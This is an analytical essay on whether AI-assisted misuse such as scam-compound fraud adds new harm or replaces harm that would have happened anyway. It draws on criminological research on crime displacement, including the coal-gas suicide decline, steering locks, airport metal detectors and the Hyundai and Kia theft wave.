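# Does AI create new misuse or replace misuse that would have happened anyway?

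## What would it mean for AI to add misuse rather than replace it?

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break a rule. It includes fraud, hacking, propaganda, nonconsensual sexual images, cheating at school and, in the most serious cases, attempts to build weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. People did or attempted all of these things before AI could help them. An act of AI misuse may therefore replace one that the same person would have carried out with older tools, or it may add harm that would not otherwise have happened. The difference matters for policy because restricting AI prevents little if offenders go back to the tools they used before. Criminologists have argued since the 1970s over the similar question of whether easy opportunities create crime or only determine where and how people already set on crime will commit it.

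Fraud shows why it is hard to tell whether AI adds misuse or replaces it. *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, includes the account of a Burmese man whose captors forced him in 2022 to charm strangers online into sending money. He said that ChatGPT, released late that year, transformed the work. It wrote poems and flirtatious messages for him, so he could woo dozens of targets at once, and the victims trusted him more.

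AI may have increased the harm, but the man was already deceiving people by hand, in a business that did not depend on chatbots. AI added harm if he went on to take money from twice as many people. But if his bosses held him to a fixed target and he reached it in half the time, the victims lost roughly what they would have lost anyway. To tell which happened, we would need to know how much he took before and after the chatbot arrived, and have some idea of what the rest of the compound did with the time it saved.

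Official counts have the same gap. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center as "AI related", with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion reported for 2025. The label shows that a complaint involved AI, but not what the offender would have done without it. The overall trend is also weak evidence. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, mostly before chatbots were in wide use, and then took three years to double again. Growth was slower after chatbots arrived, but it might have slowed even more without them. The criminologist Maras concludes in *AI crime* that nobody knows how common such crime is worldwide, because countries share neither definitions nor a standard way of collecting the data.

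### Four things that may have happened

AI replaces misuse when an offender uses it to do the same harm he would have done without it. For example, a scammer might use a chatbot to write his messages but still contact the same number of people and take the same amount of money. If AI lets him run the same scam on a larger scale, it adds misuse even though his method is old. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a case study of fraud networks that the company had banned from ChatGPT, reports that most of the scammers fitted AI into schemes they already ran and used it for translation, messages and social media posts. This doesn't establish that AI merely replaced misuse, because OpenAI also describes it as a "scaling and efficiency tool" for the scammers, and scaling up an existing scheme makes the fraud larger.

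The same people may instead commit more offences, or succeed at more of them. This is intensification, and it counts as added harm even though neither the offender nor the method is new, because harm is measured by what happens to victims. Suppose a scammer would have defrauded five people by hand and defrauds eight with a chatbot. Three people lose money they would otherwise have kept. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office, pointed out that a store that makes shoplifting easy causes more theft both by tempting more people to steal and by making each thief more efficient. For hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates this extra efficiency into a higher chance that each attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger and better defended victims. An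 offender who makes no more attempts than before can still do more damage by succeeding more often or by hitting bigger targets.

Offenders may also switch from one crime to another. If a burglar takes up AI-assisted fraud instead, fraud rises and burglary falls, so the fraud figures alone overstate the net harm. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, calls a shift benign when the new offending does less harm than the old and malign when it does more. A thief who switches from snatching handbags to emptying retirement accounts probably does more harm, even if the number of offences falls.

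AI also adds misuse through newcomers, people who commit this kind of misuse only because AI made it possible, easy or acceptable to them. Someone who uses AI in their first fraud isn't necessarily a newcomer. Insurance Journal also describes Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who flew to Bangkok for what he believed was a customer service job. Abductors took him from the airport to a compound on the border of Myanmar and Thailand, where he used ChatGPT to pose as a Texas cattle rancher and win the trust of American estate agents. He became a scammer because he was abducted, and the compound would have put him to work even without a chatbot. By contrast, a man who uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague is a newcomer if he would never have learned photo editing to do it.

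Even a newcomer's harm does not always add its full amount to the total, since a new scammer may defraud someone whom another scammer would have defrauded the following week. The replacement ratio measures this effect as the share of AI-assisted harm that is offset by a fall in harm done without AI.

### New capability

Whether AI gives people new capabilities is a separate question from who offends and how often. AI gives an actor a new capability if it lets them cause a harm that they could not have caused without it at the same scale and cost. Whether a capability counts as new therefore depends on the actor, the scale and the cost.

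AI can add misuse by giving people skills they lack. The research group C4ADS (2026), working with the Associated Press, examined software that scam compounds in Southeast Asia use. One product contained a roleplay chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that a user could load with knowledge of a particular industry. C4ADS thinks it may let scammers of varying educational backgrounds play highly technical roles. That ability would be new for a scammer who left school at twelve, but not for one who had trained as an engineer. AI can also add misuse by letting one person work at the scale of a group. A large gang could already keep up dozens of fake courtships in an evening, but one man typing by hand could not. Lower costs can add misuse too. The translation tool that C4ADS studied covers more than 100 languages, and although a rich organisation could have hired interpreters for all of them, few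 frauds would have earned enough to cover the wages.

AI can enable new misuse by a person working alone even if it enables nothing new for an organised gang. Some AI companies define their danger thresholds partly by who the user is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company document whose threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to a non-expert. The matching threshold for hacking concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field.

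New capabilities also don't always add harm, since many people who gain a dangerous capability will never use it. Misuse can rise even without a new capability. For example, a student who could always have copied an essay from a free website in a minute may have refused because that was plainly cheating. If the same student sees nothing wrong with handing in a chatbot's draft, AI has added misuse.

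### Why opportunity might matter

The reasons to expect that easier crime will mean more crime come from theories about opportunity, the conditions that make an offence possible and worthwhile. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out the best known of these, routine activity theory, in 1979. Under this theory, a predatory crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of a capable guardian, which is anyone whose presence would discourage the act, more often a neighbour than a police officer. Crime can therefore rise even if there are no more offenders and they are no more motivated. Felson and Clarke use this theory to explain why burglary grew in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. More women took paid jobs, so more houses stood empty during the day, and the electronic goods inside them became light enough to carry off. They report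 that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set sold that year.

Okindo's work shows how AI can fit into this scheme. His targets, estate agents, were easy to find because they advertise on property websites. Their ability to notice when something sounded wrong partly protected them, and he told Reuters that a realtor would spot the scam if he missed any point. ChatGPT weakened this guardian by giving him local expressions and credible answers about housing markets. It can also strengthen a guardian. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, but this compares numbers of uses and doesn't measure how much money either side gained or saved.

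The rational choice view, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s, holds that offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward of getting what they want, usually in a hurry and with poor information. They pay more attention to the chance that someone will stop them on the spot than to a distant prison sentence. Felson and Clarke stress that such choices make sense only within narrow categories of offence. For example, a joyrider looks for acceleration, while a thief who strips cars looks for parts that will sell. If that is right, there is unlikely to be one answer for all "AI crime". A chatbot may remove the main obstacle to romance fraud in a foreign language but leave the main obstacle to another offence, such as the need for laboratory skill, in place.

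Criminologists call tools that make an offence easier, such as telephones and guns, crime facilitators. Felson and Clarke note that in the 1990s the United States had homicide rates many times higher than Britain's, yet lower rates of car theft and burglary. They attribute the difference to handguns, which allow a quick and deadly attack even on a stronger victim. Countries differ in many ways, so the comparison alone is not enough to establish that conclusion. But it illustrates how a tool would intensify crime, with many more deaths in a population that is no more criminal. Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar approach in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, where its risk modelling starts from what AI can add to the "criminal toolkit".

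### Displacement, and why AI runs the other way

An older, opposing suspicion is that opportunity only redirects crime that would happen anyway. Looking back in 2012 on decades of this debate, Clarke argued that reducing opportunity should reduce crime if opportunity is a cause of it, but should move crime elsewhere if opportunity merely determines when and where it occurs. Criminologists call this movement displacement and usually distinguish changes of place, time, target, method and crime type, sometimes adding a change of offender as a sixth kind.

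AI displaces misuse only if other misuse falls as the AI-assisted kind rises. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. If the people running them had previously targeted Chinese speakers and then stopped, the crime moved to new victims, but if they targeted speakers of all three languages, they added victims. The table lists uses of AI, most of them described by OpenAI, C4ADS or Maras, and the fall in other misuse that an investigator would have to find before calling each one displacement.

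| What shifts | Example with AI | What would have to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A gang courts victims in a country whose language none of its members speaks | Its fraud in the countries where it worked before |
| Time | Automated replies, a feature C4ADS found in scam software, keep victims talking while the staff sleep | Fraud during the old working hours |
| Target | A network, probably in Nigeria, asks ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans through advertisements, as OpenAI reports | Fraud against the people it used to approach |
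| Method | A caller clones a grandchild's voice, a tactic that victims in Maras suspected, where he once only pretended to be the grandchild | Calls that rely on pretence alone |
| Crime type | A card thief uses deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) to pose as a homeowner and sell the house | Card theft |
| Offender | Scammers with little schooling take over technical roles with the help of a roleplay chatbot | Fraud by the specialists who used to play those roles |

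Guerette would exclude the last row of the table. He calls it replacement when new offenders take the place of old ones, and uses "displacement" only for the changes offenders make to carry on when their opportunities shrink. Applied strictly, his definition would exclude nearly everything in the table, because AI increases opportunities. For AI, "displacement" has to cover shifts that follow either an increase or a decrease in opportunities.

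Most research on displacement examines what happens when steering locks, cameras or police patrols remove opportunities for crime. It usually finds that only part of the crime moves, if any does. AI adds opportunities instead of removing them. Felson and Clarke believe that if removing opportunities lowers crime, adding them undeniably raises it. *Crime Prevention* makes a similar argument based on everyday life, where cheap cigarettes encourage smoking and easy credit encourages borrowing.

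The inference seems sound about the direction of the effect, but the size is much less certain because the two changes act on different people. A steering lock thwarts people who already steal cars, while a new tool reaches everybody, including many people who have never considered the offence. A study of thwarted car thieves contains little information about them. Learning may also be hard to undo, since a person who learned to commit a fraud with a chatbot's help might continue after losing access to it. An experiment could measure the effect directly, but as Felson and Clarke observe, it would be unethical to create new opportunities for burglary and see what happens.

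### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Researchers who test AI systems use the term "uplift" for the improvement in an actor's performance on a harmful task when AI is added to the tools they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, on the ground that it presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In a typical uplift study, one group attempts a task with a model and another attempts it without one. This measures what people can do when a researcher asks them to try, but not how many would try unasked or what they would have done without AI. A large uplift therefore does not by itself establish added harm.

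Whether an AI system adds misuse can depend on the baseline, which is the situation without that system, against which researchers measure its effect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk that a model adds beyond existing tools and models, some of which may themselves be AI. A new chatbot may help a scammer far more than a dictionary would, but hardly more than an open-weight model, which he can download and run outside its developer's control. If he was already using such a model to defraud more people than he could have by hand, AI has added harm, but the new chatbot has added almost none.

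## When an opportunity for crime is removed, how much crime moves elsewhere?

Criminologists have tracked what people do after an opportunity disappears, to test whether crime just moves elsewhere. Their best-known case is about suicide rather than crime.

### The coal-gas case

In the early 1960s British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers later changed how they made gas, then switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. They were not trying to prevent suicide, so the change was unrelated to how many people wanted to die. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of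 the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people switched methods. Forty percent of 5,714 is about 2,290 gas deaths. Gas deaths fell almost to zero, but total suicides fell by only 2,021, so deaths by other methods must have risen by roughly 260. Even if all 260 people would otherwise have used gas, only about one in nine switched. The share could be higher if suicides by other methods would have fallen anyway, but the trend in the rest of Europe makes that unlikely.

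*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas fell, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such a change. But suicides by other methods generally rose, and in some age and sex groups the rise seemed to compensate for the fall in gas suicides. Unemployment may explain part of this rise. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. This doesn't show that unemployment caused the rise, since two figures that move in the same direction for years will correlate even if neither affects the other.

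The evidence from elsewhere is also less clear. In Scotland and the Netherlands, removing poisonous domestic gas had a smaller effect on the overall suicide rate. In *Crime as Opportunity: A Note on Domestic Gas Suicide in Britain and the Netherlands* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew think a growing tendency to suicide in both countries hid the benefit, but they concede that their data do not rule out a switch to other methods.

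Most people in England and Wales did not switch from gas to another method of suicide. Clarke and Mayhew conclude that people choose suicide when their moral restraints weaken and they have access to a means that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Gas was already in the home, and the alternatives took more preparation or frightened people more. In Birmingham the suicide rate fell by 45 percent between 1963 and 1969 without any increase in violent methods. In *Crime As Opportunity*, a Home Office study from the 1970s, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues infer that most people who would have used gas were unwilling to use a more unpleasant method. They add that some may have attempted suicide with drugs instead and survived because hospitals had become better at reviving them.

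Suicide has not been a crime in England and Wales since 1961, but criminologists use the case because suicide looks like the act of a deeply motivated person. If removing one method prevents many suicides, it is harder to argue that a casual thief who is stopped from stealing one car will always steal another. The comparison is imperfect because a thief who lives by stealing keeps needing money and can learn from each attempt, so he may have more reason to adapt than his weaker motivation would suggest.

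### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

Car theft provides a more direct test. A steering-column lock stops the wheel from turning without the key. West Germany required one on new cars and on all but the slowest motorcycles from July 1961. By the end of June 1962, such vehicles already on the road had to have one too. British manufacturers agreed to fit locks only to new cars, and all new cars had them from 1971. For years afterwards, a thief in Britain could still look for an older car without a lock.

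*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that motor vehicle thefts in West Germany were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960. Mayhew and colleagues had reported a 62 percent fall for cars, but Webb explains that the earlier count included motorcycles and the later one did not. Car thefts per registered vehicle kept falling through the 1970s.

Some German theft did move from cars to mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70 percent of stolen vehicles by 1980. The steering-lock law exempted the slowest mopeds, and a thief can force a lock more easily with handlebars than with a steering wheel, or lift the front wheel and push. A later helmet law made motorcycle theft riskier, because a rider without a helmet was conspicuous. Motorcycle theft fell sharply, but Webb found no sign that thieves went back to cars. He thinks this fits with the locks having broken up a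 car-theft culture among juveniles, so that few of them still knew how to steal a car or thought of doing it.

In Britain the locks protected the cars that had them, but not car owners as a whole. Mayhew and colleagues sampled cars stolen in London in 1969 and 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9 percent of the first sample and 5.1 percent of the second, although they had become a slightly larger share of cars on the road. The risk to older cars nearly doubled. Among stolen motorcycles and commercial vehicles, which the agreement did not cover, the share of new models rose from 19 to 22.5 percent. This suggests that the locks caused the fall for cars, rather than thieves losing interest in new vehicles generally. Theft was also rising nationally, by 42 percent between 1969 and 1973 in Webb's figures, so displacement accounted for only part of the extra risk to older cars.

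Mayhew and colleagues expected this displacement to shrink as old cars were scrapped. In 1973 thieves took about one in 32 of London's unprotected cars. By 1980, when about 81 percent of cars had locks, they would have had to take one in 13 of the unprotected cars to steal the same number. Webb reports that the national theft rate did level off in the 1980s, rising only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles over the decade. Thefts from inside vehicles doubled over the same period, although Webb attributes some of the increase to better reporting and more attractive car stereos. Owners also recovered a shrinking share of stolen cars, which suggests that the locks discouraged joyriders more than professionals.

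The same thing happened with electronic immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting without the right key. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* concludes that steering locks slowed the rise in theft but didn't stop it, and that immobilisers mattered more. According to Russell Webster's summary of that research, thieves at first switched to older cars without immobilisers, and theft fell steeply only once most cars had them. How much crime moves therefore depends partly on how many similar targets are still easy to reach.

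### What reviews of many studies found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that change the setting of a crime rather than the offender. Many of the evaluations tested for several kinds of displacement, and Guerette counts 572 tests in all. Researchers observed displacement in 26 percent of the tests and the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in 27 percent. In a diffusion of benefits, crime also falls among places or targets that the measure did not cover.

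| What might shift | Number of tests | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Crime type | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion balance overall because of the tests of place, which make up nearly half the total. In the other 300 tests, researchers observed displacement 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. This matters for AI misuse because moving to another street doesn't help an online fraudster. He is more likely to change his method or target, and criminologists have studied those changes less.

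Percentages like these also don't distinguish a trivial shift from a complete one. Guerette and Bowers found only 13 studies with suitable data on place for estimating how much crime moved. On average, when crime did move, less of it moved than the measure had prevented. Older reviews reached similar conclusions with cruder methods. One from 1993 found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies.

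Policing that concentrates on small areas produces much the same result. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) identified 44 eligible studies, 16 of which had results that could be pooled. Crime and disorder fell significantly in the areas that police targeted. They also fell in surrounding areas, but that change was not statistically significant.

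Displacement was uncommon in 43 evaluations of measures covering neighbourhoods or larger areas, and a pooled analysis of 20 found no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits to nearby areas overall. So far, this evidence does not support the objection that small projects only move crime just outside the area researchers study.

Most of these evaluations looked for displacement only as a side effect, but a 1990s study in Jersey City, New Jersey, made it a main outcome. Weisburd and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, call it the first such attempt they knew of. They chose one area with a high concentration of drug dealing and violent crime and another known for street prostitution. Police worked intensively in both areas but not in the neighbouring streets. *Does crime just move around the corner?* reports that observers watched the target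 areas and their surroundings for more than 6,000 periods of 20 minutes each. Direct observation avoids a problem with police records, which can show more crime simply because more officers are there to record it.

Drug dealing and prostitution did not just move to neighbouring streets, where conditions improved too. Offenders told interviewers that other people controlled those areas and that working there would be risky. Some instead found new ways to carry on where they were. These often required more effort to avoid the police and may have reduced how much business they could do. Counts of crime in the surrounding streets would have missed these changes in method.

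### Calculating how much moved

*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003) introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in a nearby area with the gain in the area that received the measure. It uses crime counts before (0) and after (1) in the target area A, a surrounding buffer B and a control area C, which should be similar to the others but too far away for the measure to affect it:

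(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Suppose that burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 50 to 55 in the buffer, and stay at 200 in the control area. The numerator is 55/200 − 50/200, or 0.025, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.2. The quotient is −0.125, which means that one eighth of the burglaries removed from the target area moved to the buffer. The raw counts give the same fraction, since the buffer had five more burglaries and the target area had 40 fewer.

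The control area matters when crime is changing everywhere. If burglaries there had risen from 200 to 220, the buffer's increase from 50 to 55 would have been the same 10% rise. The top line, and therefore the quotient, would then be zero, giving no sign that burglars had moved.

If crime fell in the target area relative to the control area, a negative quotient suggests displacement and a positive one suggests diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains that a value between 0 and −1 means some net benefit remained, and a value below −1 means displacement erased the gain. The quotient counts every crime equally, so it would not show that burglars in the neighboring area had started attacking people they found at home.

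The quotient also doesn't show how much of the result could be due to chance. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, found no way to provide confidence intervals for the quotient, so he devised a measure based on differences, for which he could. This is a serious problem when counts are small. If burglaries occur independently of each other, the difference between counts of 50 and 55 has a standard error of about 10, twice the apparent displacement. Researchers running an evaluation of this size could easily miss real displacement or report displacement that didn't happen. A single study that finds no displacement is therefore weak evidence, and the case for low displacement rests on many studies together.

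### Why only part of it moves

In a 1987 paper, *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke argued that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", the features that make it attractive or possible for some people and not others. For theft, these include how much cash it yields, how much skill and planning it takes, whether the thief needs partners, whether he must confront the victim and how he judges the act morally. An offender who loses one opportunity will move readily to another crime only if its properties suit him too.

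A burglar who faces a new alarm might learn to disable it or pick a house without one. He is much less likely to rob a bank, which needs a team and carries a heavier sentence, or to rob people in the street, which means confronting them. In the 1970s, Mayhew and colleagues called a shift within the same category of crime "specific" displacement and a shift to a quite different category "general" displacement. They expected specific displacement to be much more common. A youth who would take a car because he has missed the last bus will not usually mug a passer-by for the fare instead. They rejected the idea that some people have antisocial tendencies that must come out in one crime or another.

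Familiarity also limits displacement. Guerette notes that offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know. Exploring a new place or learning a new method takes time, so even a highly motivated offender may commit fewer crimes for a while. Others give up. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

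Offenders who do switch may still cause less harm. After one English scheme put gates across the alleys behind houses, more burglars eventually began to enter from the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

A related explanation for diffusion is that offenders rarely know exactly where a measure begins and ends. According to Guerette, they may overestimate their risk of being caught, or decide that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort, and so avoid unprotected targets too.

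### What the studies could have missed

The reviews may underestimate displacement, because researchers can count burglaries in neighbouring streets more easily than they can track a burglar who turns to something else. Guerette warns that offenders may move to places whose data researchers cannot obtain, or to offences that police seldom hear about, such as internet fraud. Displacement is harder to rule out when offenders have many alternatives. It is also hard to detect when they scatter, since a hundred offenders spread across a country will hardly change the figures in any one place.

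Most evaluations also follow crime for only a short period, while the British shift towards professional car theft took a decade or more. Early results could miss people who need time to learn a new technique, as well as benefits that grow as fewer young people learn the old one.

Not all offenders resemble the shoplifters and joyriders in much of this research. Guerette expects more displacement from career criminals, people who steal to pay for an addiction and people who commit crime for money. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a briefing by the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), makes a similar point about organised groups. Human traffickers have money, contacts and experience in several countries, so they can move their business much further than a burglar who knows one neighbourhood. The briefing also notes that research has focused on neighbouring streets and suburbs,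 so it would miss such long moves.

### Metal detectors and terrorism

Terrorism is the hardest case for the view that displacement is small. American airports installed metal detectors and began screening passengers in the early 1970s. An early analysis by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether other attacks had replaced the hijackings. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to look for a lasting change in each type of attack after the detectors were installed. Their statistical model allowed each type to depend on past levels of the others.

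After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and incidents in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages all increased. When governments fortified their embassies, there were fewer barricade incidents there in the long run but more assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* presents Enders's work on the detectors as evidence of one-for-one substitution into other attacks that take complex planning.

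Later researchers confirmed the pattern but not the precise amount. In a 2006 analysis, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport security, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime research. On average there were about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more terrorist events of other kinds. When the researchers combined all the events, they found no significant effect.

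This is consistent with complete displacement but does not prove it. Four of the five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so the five are not independent tests. Terrorism was changing for other reasons in those years, and some of the rise in kidnapping might have happened without metal detectors. A count of events also gives the hijacking of an airliner with a hundred passengers the same weight as the kidnapping of one executive. A Public Safety Canada summary of counter-terrorism research notes an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations. A more recent analysis, limited to groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, found a mixture of displacement and diffusion across types of attack, targets and weapons.

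Cornish and Clarke's theory helps explain why terrorists might switch to other crimes more than car thieves do. Hijackings and kidnappings can both provide publicity and hostages to bargain with, so a group that can no longer do one can pursue the same goal with the other. The group also has members who can plan for months. A joyrider wants to drive that night, and may just give up if the cars nearby are locked.

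Most people who misuse AI fall somewhere between the two. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia have staff, money and a constant need for income, so if they lost access to a chatbot they would probably work hard to replace it. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague on impulse might not bother. The older research therefore gives reason to expect very different amounts of displacement from different users of the same AI tool. Police takedowns of online criminal services are a closer test of how determined offenders respond online.

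## When a new opportunity for crime appears, does total crime rise?

A wave of car theft in the United States is the closest parallel to a harmful technique suddenly becoming public. Researchers can use it as a natural experiment to check whether thefts by the new method replaced other thefts or added to them.

### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

About nine million Hyundais and Kias on American roads had no immobiliser, according to Shapiro's *Challenging A Viral Vehicle Theft Dare* (2023). In 2015, only 26 percent of the two companies' American models had one as standard, compared with 96 percent of other makers' models, according to *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Vice reported that both companies fitted immobilisers in Europe and in Canada, where the law requires them. In 2021, a group of Milwaukee teenagers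 who called themselves the Kia Boys began posting videos that showed how to steal the unprotected cars.

The videos became widely popular around June 2022. In Chicago, thieves took 551 Hyundais and Kias in the first half of that year and 6,250 in the second, according to USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023). Chicago is only 90 miles from Milwaukee, where these thefts had peaked almost a year earlier. The cars had been equally easy to steal all along, so the change must have come from what people knew or what they wanted to do.

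Insurance claims followed a similar pattern nationally. Until 2020, Hyundais and Kias had about the average rate of theft claims, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). In the second half of 2023, they had 11.7 claims a year for every 1,000 insured cars. That was more than 11 times their rate in early 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other brands, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). Some claims were for stolen parts or belongings, but claims for whole cars followed much the same trend.

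The videos can't explain all of the increase, because the method was spreading before they became popular. In Milwaukee, Hyundais and Kias went from 6 percent of stolen vehicles in 2019 to 71 percent by April 2021. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026) found that the two brands' share of thefts in Los Angeles also began to climb in 2020. Thieves in these cities had presumably learned from each other, and the method might eventually have reached other cities the same way. The videos may therefore have only made some of the later thefts happen sooner.

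Ernesto Lopez of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, argues in Michigan Public's *How one city took on rising car thefts* (2024) that the videos increased the motivation to steal cars as well as the opportunity. Some teenagers turned stealing cars into a contest, timing themselves and posting the results. A comparison with Canada could help separate the two effects, since Canadians could watch the same videos but had few cars the method would work on.

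### Did thefts of other cars fall?

If thieves had just switched from other makes to Hyundais and Kias, thefts of other makes should have fallen. *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) tested this with police records from 60 large cities between January 2021 and August 2023. The sample excludes Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles, where the theft method had spread early. The paper compared thefts of the two makes with thefts of all others before and after June 2022, assuming both would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Hyundai and Kia thefts rose by about 650 percent relative to the rest, or roughly 64,000 extra thefts in 15 months.

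That comparison alone could exaggerate the effect, because a thief who switches from a Honda to a Kia adds to one count and subtracts from the other. Rollins therefore also grouped the cities by how many Facebook friendships linked them to Milwaukee, as a measure of how likely residents were to see the videos. The table shows his figures for average monthly thefts per 10,000 people. The last column is a replacement ratio calculated from those figures, on the extreme assumption that switching explains the whole fall in thefts of other makes.

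| Cities | Hyundai and Kia, before and after | Other makes, before and after | Fall in other makes as a share of the Hyundai and Kia rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More connected to Milwaukee (34) | 0.22 → 1.76 | 3.57 → 3.51 | 4% |
| Less connected (26) | 0.17 → 0.75 | 4.43 → 4.15 | 48% |

Total thefts rose in both groups, so replacement was at most partial. Thefts of other makes fell least in the cities where Hyundai and Kia thefts rose most. Switching would have produced the opposite pattern, so the 48 percent is weak evidence of it. Using a fuller statistical model, Rollins estimates that greater exposure to the videos led to one extra theft of another make for every five extra thefts of Hyundais and Kias. Perhaps the police had too many cases to deter other thieves, or some people who had learned to steal on a Kia moved on to other cars.

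The extra car thefts might have replaced other kinds of crime. Rollins checked this with FBI data from 825 police departments for 2021 and 2022. Vehicle theft rose 22 percent more in the cities with closer ties to Milwaukee, or about half a theft per 10,000 people a month. Other property crime would have had to fall by 3 or 4 percent to offset that. It rose by about 4 percent, and a fall that large is well outside the margin of error. But a fall of little more than 1 percent across all other offences would also have offset the extra thefts, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

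Nobody knows exactly how many cars of other makes thieves would have taken without the videos, because car theft was already rising for other reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that thefts of most commonly stolen models in Philadelphia doubled between 2019 and 2022, while Hyundai thefts rose by more than 400 percent and Kia thefts by more than 700 percent. In Los Angeles, Jobanputra and colleagues' trend line rises from 48 thefts a day in August 2019 to 76 in October 2021. Hyundais and Kias made up about 17 percent of thefts in 2021 and 2022, or about 13 a day at that peak, so other makes must account for more than half of the increase. If thefts of other makes would otherwise have kept rising, a flat line after June 2022 could hide some switching to Hyundais and Kias.

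Other makes are also an imperfect comparison group, because some had weaknesses of their own. IIHS's *Camaro ZL1 tops chart of most-stolen vehicles* describes a spike in Chevrolet Camaro thefts. General Motors offered a software fix for the cars in 2025.

### The fall after the software update

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free update that stops the car from starting without its key if the driver locked it with the remote fob. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 46 percent fewer theft claims for updated cars than for similar cars without the update. Vandalism claims were 50 percent higher, probably because thieves broke in, failed to start the car and left. The update still reduced the harm, because a smashed window costs the owner much less than a stolen car.

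Between mid-2023 and December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars fell by about 70 percent. The update can't have directly caused the whole fall. The institute counted 41 percent of eligible Hyundais as updated by the end of 2024, and a 46 percent reduction for 41 percent of the cars would lower the total by only 19 percent. Insurance Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) gives Hyundai's higher figure of 68 percent updated, but even that would imply a fall of only 31 percent. Claims also fell for cars without the update. Thieves may have assumed that any Hyundai would be hard to steal, which would be a diffusion of benefits, or stealing these cars may have become less fashionable.

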